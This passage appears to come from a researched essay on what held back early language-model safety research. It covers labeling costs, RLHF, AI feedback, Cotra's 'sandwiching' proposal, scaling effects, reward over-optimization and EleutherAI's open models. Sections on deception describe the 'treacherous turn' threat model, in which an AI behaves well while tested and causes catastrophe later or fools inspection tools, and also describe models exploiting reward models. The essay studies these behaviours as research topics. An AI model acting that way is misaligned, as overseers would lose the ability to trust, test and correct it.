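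The saving left labelers unable to catch mistakes carried over from earlier summaries, because they judged each summary only against the text the model had been given at that step. Nakano and colleagues accepted a similar compromise for WebGPT. Labelers could approve a false answer because they judged only whether its claims were supported by a reliable source or were common knowledge. Checking the facts independently would have been slow and subjective.

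More money for wages would have done little to solve these problems. Researchers first had to find a way for people to judge such work, a problem known as scalable oversight. The book project was safety research because it addressed that problem.

Some disagreements had no correct answer that labels could teach. OpenAI could use its researchers' judgment as the standard for Reddit summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues warned that this would often be inappropriate where people disagree about how a model should behave. They suggested hiring labelers from the groups that the model would affect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their 40 contractors, who mostly spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia, did not represent everyone who would use the model. A larger budget could have paid for a broader group, but someone would still have had to decide whose preferences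 counted.

### Labels from AI

Language models can now produce many of these labels. A developer gives a model the instructions and the competing outputs, and the model picks one. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* estimates that AI labels for Reddit summaries cost $0.06 per comparison, less than a tenth of its estimate for human labels. At that price, a set as large as OpenAI's would cost about $3,900. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which people rated models trained on AI feedback at least as highly as those trained on human feedback.

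The saving is larger when a model ranks many answers at once. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that labeling nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and roughly ¥150 with people. But GPT-3.5's labels on mathematics were right only 56% of the time. Labeling in several stages raised this to 80% for ¥0.03 more per prompt.

AI labelers also share biases, which extra labels don't remove. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes models that can favor longer answers, favor text they wrote themselves, or choose differently depending on the order of the answers. A developer who trains on a million such labels could repeat the mistake of 2019, although the labels would cost much less.

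One remedy is to have people label only the comparisons that AI gets wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o labeled Reddit summaries almost as well as people did. When people corrected a selected 7% of the labels, the resulting model did better than one trained entirely on human labels. Another AI model judged the results, so human readers might disagree. Still, 7% of the comparisons OpenAI collected in 2020 is about 4,500, and labeling them would cost $6,000 at four minutes each and $20 an hour.

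In specialist work, a person may need years of training to see which answer is better. The cost comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* leaves out the higher pay of experts. If an expert charges $100 an hour and needs half an hour to compare two pieces of work, each comparison costs $50. At that price, the $86,000 that would have covered all of the 2020 Reddit comparisons would buy about 1,700 expert comparisons.

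## The view that research priorities were the limit

In March 2021 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who wanted more engineers to retrain for safety work, argued that hardly anyone was attempting a promising kind of research on models like GPT-3. She thought this was partly because people worried about advanced AI had settled on other problems before such models existed.

### Getting a model to use what it knows

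Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned a lot about illness from its training text, perhaps enough to give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it was pretrained to continue a passage the way some internet user might, so bad advice could be as likely as good. Developers needed a way to get the model's best advice and a way to tell whether they had succeeded when the model had more medical knowledge than they did.

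Cotra called such models "narrowly superhuman", meaning that they had the potential to beat some group of people, such as casual online workers but not necessarily doctors, at some task. She thought that learning to supervise them would be good practice for supervising later systems that were more capable than almost everyone at almost everything.

For a model to count, researchers had to make it by fine-tuning an existing one, preferably one with far more than a billion parameters. Simply making a model bigger did not count. The task also had to be one that a computer could not score, such as writing stories or giving advice, where a person has to judge the result. This excluded AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go, because it could learn from wins and losses.

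An ideal project would help people train a model to do a task better than they could do it themselves. It would then show that supervising a model 10 or 100 times larger would not take much more work, and look for faults such as lying. Cotra knew of no paper that did all of this. Stiennon and colleagues had done an easier version of the first part. Their model wrote better summaries than Reddit users did, but labelers could still judge the summaries.

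### Sandwiching

Cotra proposed an experiment called "sandwiching". Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then try to help the less expert group train the model as well as the experts could.

For example, professional programmers first train a model to write short functions that solve puzzles. People who can't program then try to train an equally good one. Researchers can give them other models that explain technical terms, split a hard judgment into small parts for many people, or have the model explain its answers more simply. The programmers' model shows how good the result could have been. A simple way to score the experiment is

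share of the gap closed = (A − U) / (E − U),

where E is the score of the model that experts trained, U the score when non-experts work unaided, and A their score with help. If the three models solve 80%, 40% and 70% of the puzzles, the help has closed three-quarters of the gap.

One commenter stressed that the experts must contribute nothing to the second model, not even data, and Cotra agreed. The same commenter gave an 80% chance that nobody could make sandwiching work across many subjects without a major conceptual advance. The commenter compared the problem to drafting a contract. A business owner who knows what the business needs and a lawyer who knows the law usually produce a worse contract together than an owner who is also a legal expert.

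Cotra replied that few people had tried, so the problem could be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard. The commenter still expected researchers to learn something even from failed attempts. But anyone who shared that 80% estimate had a decent reason to work on theory first.

### Why the work was rare

Cotra wrote that until about 2019, researchers had no access to models that could outdo people at tasks of this kind. By then they had largely formed their research agendas, and many had not thought much about what such models made possible.

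People concerned with long-term risk had put more hours and dollars into other kinds of alignment research, such as theory, studies of misbehavior in simple games, and more conventional work on interpretability and reliability. Some of that conventional work also made language models safer, so Cotra's argument explains a shortage of ambitious human-feedback research better than a shortage of language-model safety research in general.

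She guessed that all projects built on human demonstrations and feedback, including commercial ones, cost at most hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Other alignment research cost tens of millions. But she suspected that very few commercial projects resembled hers, so the larger sum is a poor measure of spending on the problem she cared about.

Low interest could also sustain itself. Cotra thought that each new person in a nearly empty field makes the others more useful, because newcomers have someone to learn from, experienced researchers have someone to hire, and good results have an audience. On this account, the shortage of supervisors resulted partly from earlier choices about what to study.

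Cotra wrote that her employer, Open Philanthropy, was "very uncertain whether to prioritize this" and was not seeking grant applications on the topic. This puzzled a reader, because the summarization project had already made such work look like a standard approach. Cotra answered that the foundation did not yet know how promoting the work compared with other uses of its time and money.

Another commenter suggested that the doubt was about advertising a grant round, and that Open Philanthropy might still fund a capable person who wanted to do the work. If so, a good proposal had some chance in March 2021, but the notice gave people little reason to write one. The foundation did not call for proposals until October.

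### What Yudkowsky and Hubinger preferred

Cotra showed a draft to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both wanted more attention to what happens inside a model.

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3's medical knowledge pointed to a bigger problem, which was that the knowledge was somewhere in the weights but nobody could find it or make the model apply it. He thought human feedback only influenced the model from outside, and he had more hope for any method that began to reveal how it worked inside. He wrote that everyone would die if people understood superhuman AI as poorly as they understood GPT-3. Still, he accepted "cautious relative optimism" as a description of his view of Cotra's general area, compared with other alignment work outside MIRI. He had also been reasonably positive about the summarization project.

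Yudkowsky did not think money was the obstacle. He said that if he saw a proposal as good as the summarization project and Open Philanthropy was not funding it, he would write to other funders, and MIRI might even pay for it. He also said that every year or two he checked whether Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, had all the resources he could use, or reminded Open Philanthropy that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on that research. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that even the work Yudkowsky liked most lacked people or projects to fund.

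Hubinger made the more practical objection that a team that wanted GPT-3 to give good medical advice would spend much of its time on medical details that taught it nothing about alignment. He preferred to work directly on getting the model to answer truthfully, because researchers could then try many methods quickly. Cotra feared that people who set out to make models honest would mostly correct errors that anyone could spot, and would avoid the cases where the model knew more than they did. Hubinger had not considered this and was more persuaded by Cotra's view afterwards, though he still expected "a lot of useless product engineering".

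Neither of them rejected work on language models, but the kind they preferred required a model's weights, and outsiders could not get GPT-3's. If the whole field had adopted MIRI's priorities in 2021, researchers outside OpenAI would have had to study smaller models.

Cotra had the impression that people who already worked with large neural networks were keenest on her idea, and that most theorists were less so. Paul Christiano, who had led the summarization project, thought her idea was among the best kinds of alignment research that many people could join, but he believed his own theoretical work was a better use of his time. By December 2021, when Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast, he was at the Alignment Research Center and had previously run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. He had worked with a large model, a cluster, engineers and labelers at OpenAI, so a shortage of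 those things can hardly explain why he preferred theory.

### The doubt about deception

Some researchers held back from safety work on language models because they thought the worst danger would appear only in far more capable systems. They worried about a "treacherous turn", in which a power-seeking AI behaves well during training because it knows that people are testing it, then causes a catastrophe once it is free to act. In their view, human feedback could reward the good behavior without revealing the motive behind it, and researchers might learn nothing about the problem from experiments on GPT-3 before it was too late.

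Cotra agreed that this was a weakness, but replied that only some of the theoretical work tackled the problem directly, and that nobody knew whether that work would succeed. She also expected models to deceive people in small ways before they could do so disastrously, which would give experienced researchers something to study. And she thought that a good part of the total risk came from more ordinary failures, which her approach was better suited to address.

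Yudkowsky thought that some view of a system's internal reasoning would at least provide "a couple of warning lights". Hubinger said that if a model was already trying to fool the tools for inspecting it, people had lost. He wanted to use such tools during training to keep a model from reaching that point.

Yudkowsky also warned against reading too much into a successful sandwiching experiment. The method might have worked only because the model was too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or because training had not optimized it very hard. He wanted researchers to list such conditions along with their results. His warning was a better reason to be modest about what the experiments could prove than to avoid running them.

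### The fear of speeding up AI

Other people thought the research could do harm, because a model that gave useful answers would make a better product, and an impressive demonstration might persuade investors to put more money into AI in general.

Cotra tried to work out how large this effect would have to be. She estimated that the world spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about 100 times as much as it spent on the kind of work she proposed. If C is spending on AI and A is spending on this alignment work, an extra dollar for alignment raises A by a fraction 1/A. To speed up AI by the same proportion, that dollar would have to attract

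C / A ≈ 100

dollars of new AI investment. She thought this unlikely, since investors were already excited and laboratories were already trying hard to excite them more.

One reader objected that most AI spending went to projects that did little to bring very powerful AI closer. If only a tenth of it mattered, the dollar would need to attract just $10. Cotra doubted that safety researchers would be better at advancing AI than the people whose job it was. Another reader recommended her essay to the rest of the forum but was unpersuaded on this point, and thought the safety community had sometimes had 100 times the effect its size would suggest. Cotra admitted that demonstrations attract investors far more than written arguments do. This made her somewhat less enthusiastic, largely because she deferred to people who worried about it more.

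Both sides later argued about ChatGPT. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defense of his 2017–2020 work, one critic estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as roughly $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. If RLHF deserves half the credit and the earlier research cost $10 million, which is a guess, each dollar spent on that research did as much for capabilities as $500 of investment, five times Cotra's threshold.

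The essay gives RLHF much less credit, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would have developed the method. A second commenter thought that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway. If so, the safety researchers brought the product forward by some months or years, and are responsible only for the effects of its earlier arrival. The fear was reasonable, and ChatGPT made it look better founded than it had in 2021, but the size of the effect depends mostly on how much later the product would otherwise have arrived.

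### Whether companies would have done it anyway

The same uncertainty applies to the opposite worry, that safety researchers would waste their effort on something companies wanted anyway. Cotra expected companies to do some of this work, but to choose easy tasks and fix problems with special-purpose rules or a larger model. For example, a company that wanted a model to give medical advice would hire doctors to train it, and would have little reason to find out whether people with no medical knowledge could do the job.

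Her best evidence was that, without Christiano, a paper like the summarization one might have appeared a year or so later. That guess is hard to check, and it is consistent with the second commenter's belief that others would have done the same work eventually. But a year was a long time in a period of less than three years. The delay would have moved the paper from 2020 to 2021, and it might also have delayed later projects such as WebGPT and InstructGPT, because they used the same method and involved some of the same people.

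### What a change of mind could do

If priorities were the binding constraint, people who came to agree with Cotra should have been able to start work with what they already had, and a few could. One reader at OpenAI wrote that Cotra's proposal resembled work the company was already doing, largely because of Christiano's influence. Ought, which was building a research assistant on GPT-3, also said it was doing this kind of work.

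Cotra suggested that people who agreed with her could begin fairly soon if they ran a university lab able to fine-tune an open model such as Google's T5, or were senior researchers at a technology company who were free to choose their projects. "Most people will not be in this position," she added. A software engineer or student would first have to retrain and then find one of the few jobs available.

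Some university labs could have done more without a new grant. Training the 11-billion-parameter T5 takes about 176 GB of memory at 16 bytes per parameter, and a server with eight 32 GB V100s had 256 GB. A lab with that server could have fine-tuned T5 on human-written examples, although RLHF with several models of that size would not have fitted. It could also have trained a reward model on the Reddit comparisons that OpenAI had published. If a lab had the server and someone who knew how to use it, a lack of interest may well have stopped it from doing this work.

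A rough calculation shows how much a wider change of mind might have added. Suppose that a quarter of the 50 to 100 technical safety researchers worked mainly on language models, as estimated earlier, and that one in five of the others had switched. The number working on language models would have risen by

(3/4 × 1/5) / (1/4) = 60%,

or about 8 to 15 people. Their employers were already paying them, so the main cost would have been the research they gave up. The gain in output would have been smaller at first, since many were theorists who had never trained a large model, and they would have needed computing and access as well.

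The response to Cotra's essay is another, imperfect test of this view. Looking back about 20 months later, one reader found that there had not been much sandwiching research. Sam Bowman's group was working on an artificial version, while many other people were using RLHF to make language models do particular things. The reader thought that deliberately handicapping a model to learn something attracted less interest than making it do more.

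By then the argument for this work had been well received and Open Philanthropy had offered money for it, but researchers had still done little of it. Habit and fashion may explain that, but the difficulty of the problem may too. Cotra had warned that models might not yet be good enough to help people judge other models. Given the slow response, it is hard to believe that persuasion alone would have led to many new projects in 2019 or 2020, when models were even weaker.

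Research priorities seem to have been the tightest limit for people who already had the means to do safety research, mainly at large laboratories and perhaps at a few well-equipped universities. Elsewhere, someone persuaded to work on safety would usually still have needed a job, a supervisor or access to a model.

### Whether people moved too late

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger wrote that researchers had not really faced the problem of overseeing systems smarter than themselves, because people could still read a record of what a model had done and see whether something was wrong. If he was right, putting off sandwiching in 2021 had done little harm by 2025. But the researchers who put it off had still lost years of practice at a problem that he expected to be much harder than supervising the models of that year.

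Open Philanthropy may also have been slow to back language-model research because it had too few people to work out whether it should. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) listed hiring more aggressively for work on global catastrophic risks, which include AI, among the foundation's lessons. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described the foundation's first ten years as a time of learning about grantmaking and building a team that could spend billions of dollars well. Cotra's essay appeared in the seventh of those years.

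## Whether useful safety research needed the largest models

Whether useful safety research needed the largest models depended on the kind of research. Cotra wanted safety researchers to work on models with far more than a billion parameters. If they could have learned the same things from models of 1 billion to 10 billion parameters, GPT-3's cost and OpenAI's refusal to share its weights did little to hold them back. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 1.3-billion-parameter model takes about 21 GB of memory, which fits on a single 32 GB V100. If the important results appeared only in GPT-3-class models, the people who blamed computing and access were largely right.

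### What a billion parameters could show

OpenAI's summarization project trained RLHF models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. Stiennon and colleagues report that labelers preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate the users' summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the difference between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters. Even if length also explained a third of the gap between 61% and 43%, RLHF improved the summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did.

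In a more extreme result, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had never trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, so the comparison is better evidence about the value of RLHF than about the value of size. Still, a group could have used a small model to find out whether RLHF worked.

Larger models did make better reward models. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven of them, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and each doubling in size made them about 1.8 percentage points better at predicting labelers' choices, against 1.1 points for each doubling of the comparisons. Going from 1.3 billion to 6.7 billion parameters is about 2.4 doublings, or 4.3 points. To gain that much from labels instead, a group would have needed

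2^(4.3 / 1.1) ≈ 15

times as many comparisons. If OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons cost $86,000, fifteen times as many would have cost about $1.3 million. This stretches the trend well beyond the 64,000 comparisons that the researchers tested, but it suggests that a group limited to small models would also have needed a much larger labeling budget to match OpenAI's results.

Larger models were not always better. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for the largest InstructGPT, because the smaller models needed less compute and training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable.

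### Pushing a reward model too far

In OpenAI's summarization project, summaries got worse when OpenAI optimized too strongly for the reward model's score, a failure called over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues found that as optimization increased, the summaries with higher scores eventually tended to be the ones people liked less.

Measuring over-optimization precisely would have taken a huge number of human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead of human labelers. The gold model labeled 100,000 comparisons. They used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

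They measured how far a language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average of log(π / π₀), the same quantity that the RLHF penalty uses. With d as the square root of KL, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning, and

R = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Here α sets how much the first steps help and β sets how quickly over-optimization catches up. The second curve peaks at d = α / 2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and all the gain would be gone at d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000.

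Ordinary random error in the proxy would not produce such a fall. If the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the true score rises by

Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

for each point gained on the proxy. With equal variances, half of the gain is real. The true score would lag behind the proxy but would never go down. Since it did go down, the errors must have had some other pattern. For example, strong optimization may find unusual answers that the proxy badly overrates.

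These results were encouraging for people with small models. The values of α and β mostly changed smoothly with the proxy's size, so researchers could predict the values for one size from those for others. When Gao and colleagues replaced their usual 1.2-billion-parameter language model with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed, though they compared only two sizes. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

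Later studies have mostly supported the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits newer methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained from models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion. Performance grew roughly in proportion to

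√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL that the language model may use up. Once log M exceeds K, further labels help little unless the model may also move further from its starting point.

Size still affects how good the final model is. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that larger language models and larger judges were both associated with better results, though its analysis fits six coefficients to only 16 configurations.

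An outside group could probably have done a version of Gao and colleagues' study in 2021. The study needed no new human labels once the gold model existed. OpenAI had published its Reddit comparisons, and EleutherAI released a 6-billion-parameter model that year. Outsiders mainly lacked someone with the idea and the skill to carry it out.

### Taking very small models apart

Interpretability researchers could learn something from models far smaller than GPT-3. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how toy models with at most two layers (GPT-3 has 96) make their predictions. The toy models had only attention layers, which move information between tokens, and lacked GPT-3's MLP layers.

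A model with no layers can only learn which token tends to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer lets it combine the current token with one earlier token. In two-layer models, the researchers found "induction heads", which look for an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. Induction heads help to explain how a model can pick up a pattern from its prompt. They never appeared in the one-layer models, so even this work needed models with at least two layers to study them.

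Elhage and colleagues expected induction heads to be at least partly relevant to much larger models, but thought a full account of those models was very far off. They had made little progress in understanding MLP layers, which their toy models left out. A university could have trained the toy models without a grant for computing, but could not have checked the results in GPT-3.

### Results that changed with size

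Some studies got different results with larger models. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about health, law, conspiracy theories and other subjects on which people often repeat false beliefs. They tested some on GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, leaving 437, then wrote another 380 without testing them. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions with its best prompt, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

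Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. The small model's answer counted as truthful because it contained nothing false, so part of its advantage came from saying very little. But larger models did better when the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. The larger models seem to have learned popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

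Outsiders could have found without GPT-3 that larger models tended to be less truthful. Among EleutherAI's models, which anyone could download, the largest was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues tested GPT-3 through OpenAI's academic access, and one of them worked at OpenAI.

A small model would have been less useful for testing the remedy. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made the larger InstructGPT models more truthful on these questions, but the 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. A university group that trained only the small model might have concluded that RLHF does not improve truthfulness.

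The same problem arose when Anthropic measured whether making a model safer makes it less capable, an effect known as the alignment tax. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Before each task, they placed a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite and accurate assistant. On programming tests, the prompt lowered the smaller models' scores but raised those of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models. It also made models less toxic when a user's text was toxic, but the larger reductions appeared only in models with about 12 billion parameters or more. On a test of predicting words, however, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size.

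Research on RLHF had similar results. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that small models did much worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Models of 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when given no worked examples, and about as well when given some. They warned that researchers who studied only smaller models could reach wrong conclusions about larger ones. Anthropic had an interest in that argument because it was building large models, but the paper's results support the argument.

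Model size did not fully explain how much safety training reduced a model's other abilities. OpenAI's RLHF training lowered GPT-3's scores on several public tests, and mixing in more pretraining recovered most but not all of the loss. *Safety Tax* (2025) later found that safety training worsened the reasoning of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A researcher in 2022 who extrapolated from Anthropic's largest models to reasoning models would have been too optimistic.

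*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) found the clearest jump in performance with model size when it tested whether models can use written criticism. It gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and told them to remove up to three specific ones. The table gives the share of sentences they corrected exactly. OpenAI did not disclose the sizes of the smaller models, so those sizes are estimates.

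| Parameters | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

Scheurer and colleagues used written feedback on just 100 summaries to fine-tune the largest GPT-3 model, which then wrote summaries about as good as those of Reddit users. Someone with only the two smallest models would have had little reason to continue the work. Most of the researchers worked at New York University. OpenAI gave them API access and credits, and Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work, so in this case money and access together let a university group do this research.

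OpenAI's work on having models give criticism to humans, rather than the reverse, also depended on scale. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to point out flaws in summaries. Labelers who saw eight of these critiques found about 50% more flaws than labelers who worked alone. In summaries that a person had written to mislead, assisted labelers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labelers. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' criticisms valid, against 73% without assistance, which suggests that labelers were not just accepting whatever the model suggested.

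Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries, while small models gained little or nothing. They believed that models had "only recently reached a scale" at which this was possible on realistic tasks. But they had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, and it was less clear on artificial tasks such as addition. They also found no sign that the gap between noticing a flaw and explaining it was smaller in larger models.

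Some abilities can appear suddenly as models get larger. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) point out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the largest model 80%. Harmful abilities could appear this way too, and safety tests on the small models would miss them.

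### What no model of the period could show

Even GPT-3 was too weak to help answer some of the questions that worried people most. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach did not directly deal with problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Researchers could study a model that repeated falsehoods or exploited a reward model, but GPT-3 was almost certainly incapable of the treacherous turn that some of them feared. They could have trained a model to imitate such behavior to test their methods for detecting it, but that would not have shown whether it arises by itself.

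More safety funding would have done little about this. Training a model with ten times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $46 million based on Li's estimate of GPT-3's cost, or $120 million based on VentureBeat's, both more than effective-altruist donors gave to all AI safety work in 2019. Nobody knew whether such a model would have the abilities in question, and paying for it would also have advanced AI in general.

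Money could have made more difference at around 13 billion parameters, where Anthropic's results changed direction. Anthropic trained its models on 400 billion tokens. By the usual formula, one of 13 billion parameters took

6 × 13 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10²² operations,

or about 360 petaflop/s-days. That comes to roughly $460,000 at Li's price and $1.2 million at VentureBeat's. Fine-tuning the model would take about 208 GB of memory, which a server with eight 32 GB V100s could just about provide. The nearest model with public weights was T5-11B, which had a different design and training objective from GPT-3, so results from one might not have held for the other. A publicly available GPT-style model of this size would have let some universities check the alignment tax for themselves.

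### Whether findings from small models carry over

Recent studies can compare small and large models more directly because companies have published the weights of both. *Position* (2025), which proposes requiring leading laboratories to release small versions of their models, argues that safety methods found in small models transfer reliably to large ones. Much of its evidence concerns steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior, for example to make it refuse more requests. In one study it cites, vectors carried over from another model usually came within 5% to 10% of the success of the receiving model's own vectors for seven kinds of behavior, including refusal, toxicity and flattery. Another study found that models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters represent tokens in very similar ways.

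This is good evidence that small models are useful for developing such tools. It doesn't show that a small model will have every behavior worth studying, and a vector for a behavior doesn't help researchers who have never seen that behavior. Researchers also need access to the large model's internal activity to apply the vector.

The effects of training seem to transfer less well from small models to large ones. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning in various languages changed how readily models complied with requests, and that the change was much greater in small models than in larger ones. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that making Llama-8B answer in the user's language could reduce its safety. Translation and extra processing in English helped smaller models but did little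 for the 70-billion-parameter version. A developer who chose a safety method by testing on the small model could easily have chosen the wrong one for the large model.

These differences resemble the ones Anthropic found in 2021 and 2022. Experiments on small models have been fairly useful for learning how a failure works, but poor for predicting how much a given kind of training will help or harm a larger model.

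The table applies this to the earlier period. The sizes are rough judgments, and "API" marks work that only people OpenAI had admitted could do before November 2021.

| Kind of research | Smallest adequate model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining simple mechanisms inside a model | Two layers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLHF on easily judged tasks, and over-optimization | About 1 billion parameters | Yes, late in the year | Yes | Yes |
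| How truthfulness changes with size | A family reaching several billion | Only up to 1.5 billion | API | Yes |
| How RLHF affects a model's other abilities | About 13 billion | Only T5 | Only T5 | Only T5 |
| Training on written feedback | Somewhere between 7 billion and 175 billion | No | API, with no fine-tuning | API, with limited fine-tuning |
| Model-written critiques of realistic work | Probably close to GPT-3's size | No | API, with no fine-tuning | API, with limited fine-tuning |
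| Explaining mechanisms inside GPT-3-class models | GPT-3-class, with weights | No | No | No |
| Overseeing models that surpass experts, or that hide their aims | None existed | No | No | No |

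## What happened when more money arrived

From mid-2020, several groups received money or computing power for work that others had been unable to do. How long each group took to produce safety research helps show what had been missing. If the main shortage was of processors, groups that got them should have produced results within months. If it was of experienced people, new money would mostly have moved them between employers.

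### EleutherAI's free computing

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3. Most of them were software engineers and hobbyists, and nobody was paid a salary. The computing was free too. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) writes that Connor Leahy already had access to many TPUs, Google's AI chips, through a Google research program. In early January 2021, the group announced that CoreWeave, a cloud company, would provide enough GPUs to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave didn't charge for them, but it wanted prominent thanks, published weights and a smaller version that would be cheaper to run.

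With the TPUs, volunteers fairly quickly trained two models, with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. They left the models on their hard drives for months because they thought of them as practice. When they published them as GPT-Neo in March 2021, they were surprised by the interest. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June, eleven months after the group began.

The GPUs took much longer because of a worldwide shortage. According to EleutherAI's later history, CoreWeave's cluster was nearly ready in the second half of 2021, and the volunteers then needed two weeks to get the connections between the machines working well. They started training without enough storage for all the intermediate copies of the model they wanted to keep, and the run crashed whenever they forgot to make room. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size, came out on 9 February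 2022, thirteen months after CoreWeave's offer. By the usual formula, training it on 400 billion tokens took about 560 petaflop/s-days. That would have cost $700,000 to $1.8 million at the two prices estimated for GPT-3, but a donor with that much cash would probably have faced the same shortage.

The group did little safety research of its own in this time, although safety was one of its main reasons for building the models. Within a year it published its first contribution, an essay on what larger models meant for alignment. More than two years after the group began, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, still described its interpretability research as unpublished. They wrote that volunteers often lost enthusiasm, delivered work late or never delivered it.

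Leahy left to start a company, partly because it is hard to get people to do boring work without paying them. The company, Conjecture, opened in March 2022. Stella Biderman similarly concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, then asking them to use those skills for free. OpenAI hired two of the volunteers, including Leo Gao, first author of the 2022 study of reward-model over-optimization.

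According to a later account from someone at the Long-Term Future Fund, a safety funder, Leahy had applied for money for EleutherAI and the fund declined because the work looked mostly like capabilities research. The fund was interested in paying for alignment research instead.

Starting in August 2022, Biderman reorganized EleutherAI as a nonprofit institute and helped its main contributors find funding to work there part-time. Stability AI, a company known for image generators, gave critical support. In December the group released Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how a model changes during training. Soon nearly a dozen people were working on interpretability papers. Pay was probably part of the reason, but other organizations had also begun to publish large models, which EleutherAI said freed it to do the research it had wanted the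 models for.

The response to Pythia also shows what kind of access researchers could use. EleutherAI had promised partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX to anyone who asked, and received no serious requests. Within a week of Pythia's release, two papers had cited it and a dozen people had written to say they were pleased. GPT-NeoX needs about 40 GB of memory just to run, while the smallest Pythia models fit on almost any computer. People also had to ask for the GPT-NeoX copies, which may have put some off.

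Other groups got safety results from EleutherAI's models before EleutherAI did. Lin and colleagues tested some of these models for truthfulness in 2021, the year EleutherAI released them.

### Two open models of GPT-3's size

In May 2022, Meta released the first open model to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models designed to be about as good as OpenAI's. Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion parameters, and researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could request access to the largest, OPT-175B. The release came 23 months after GPT-3, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

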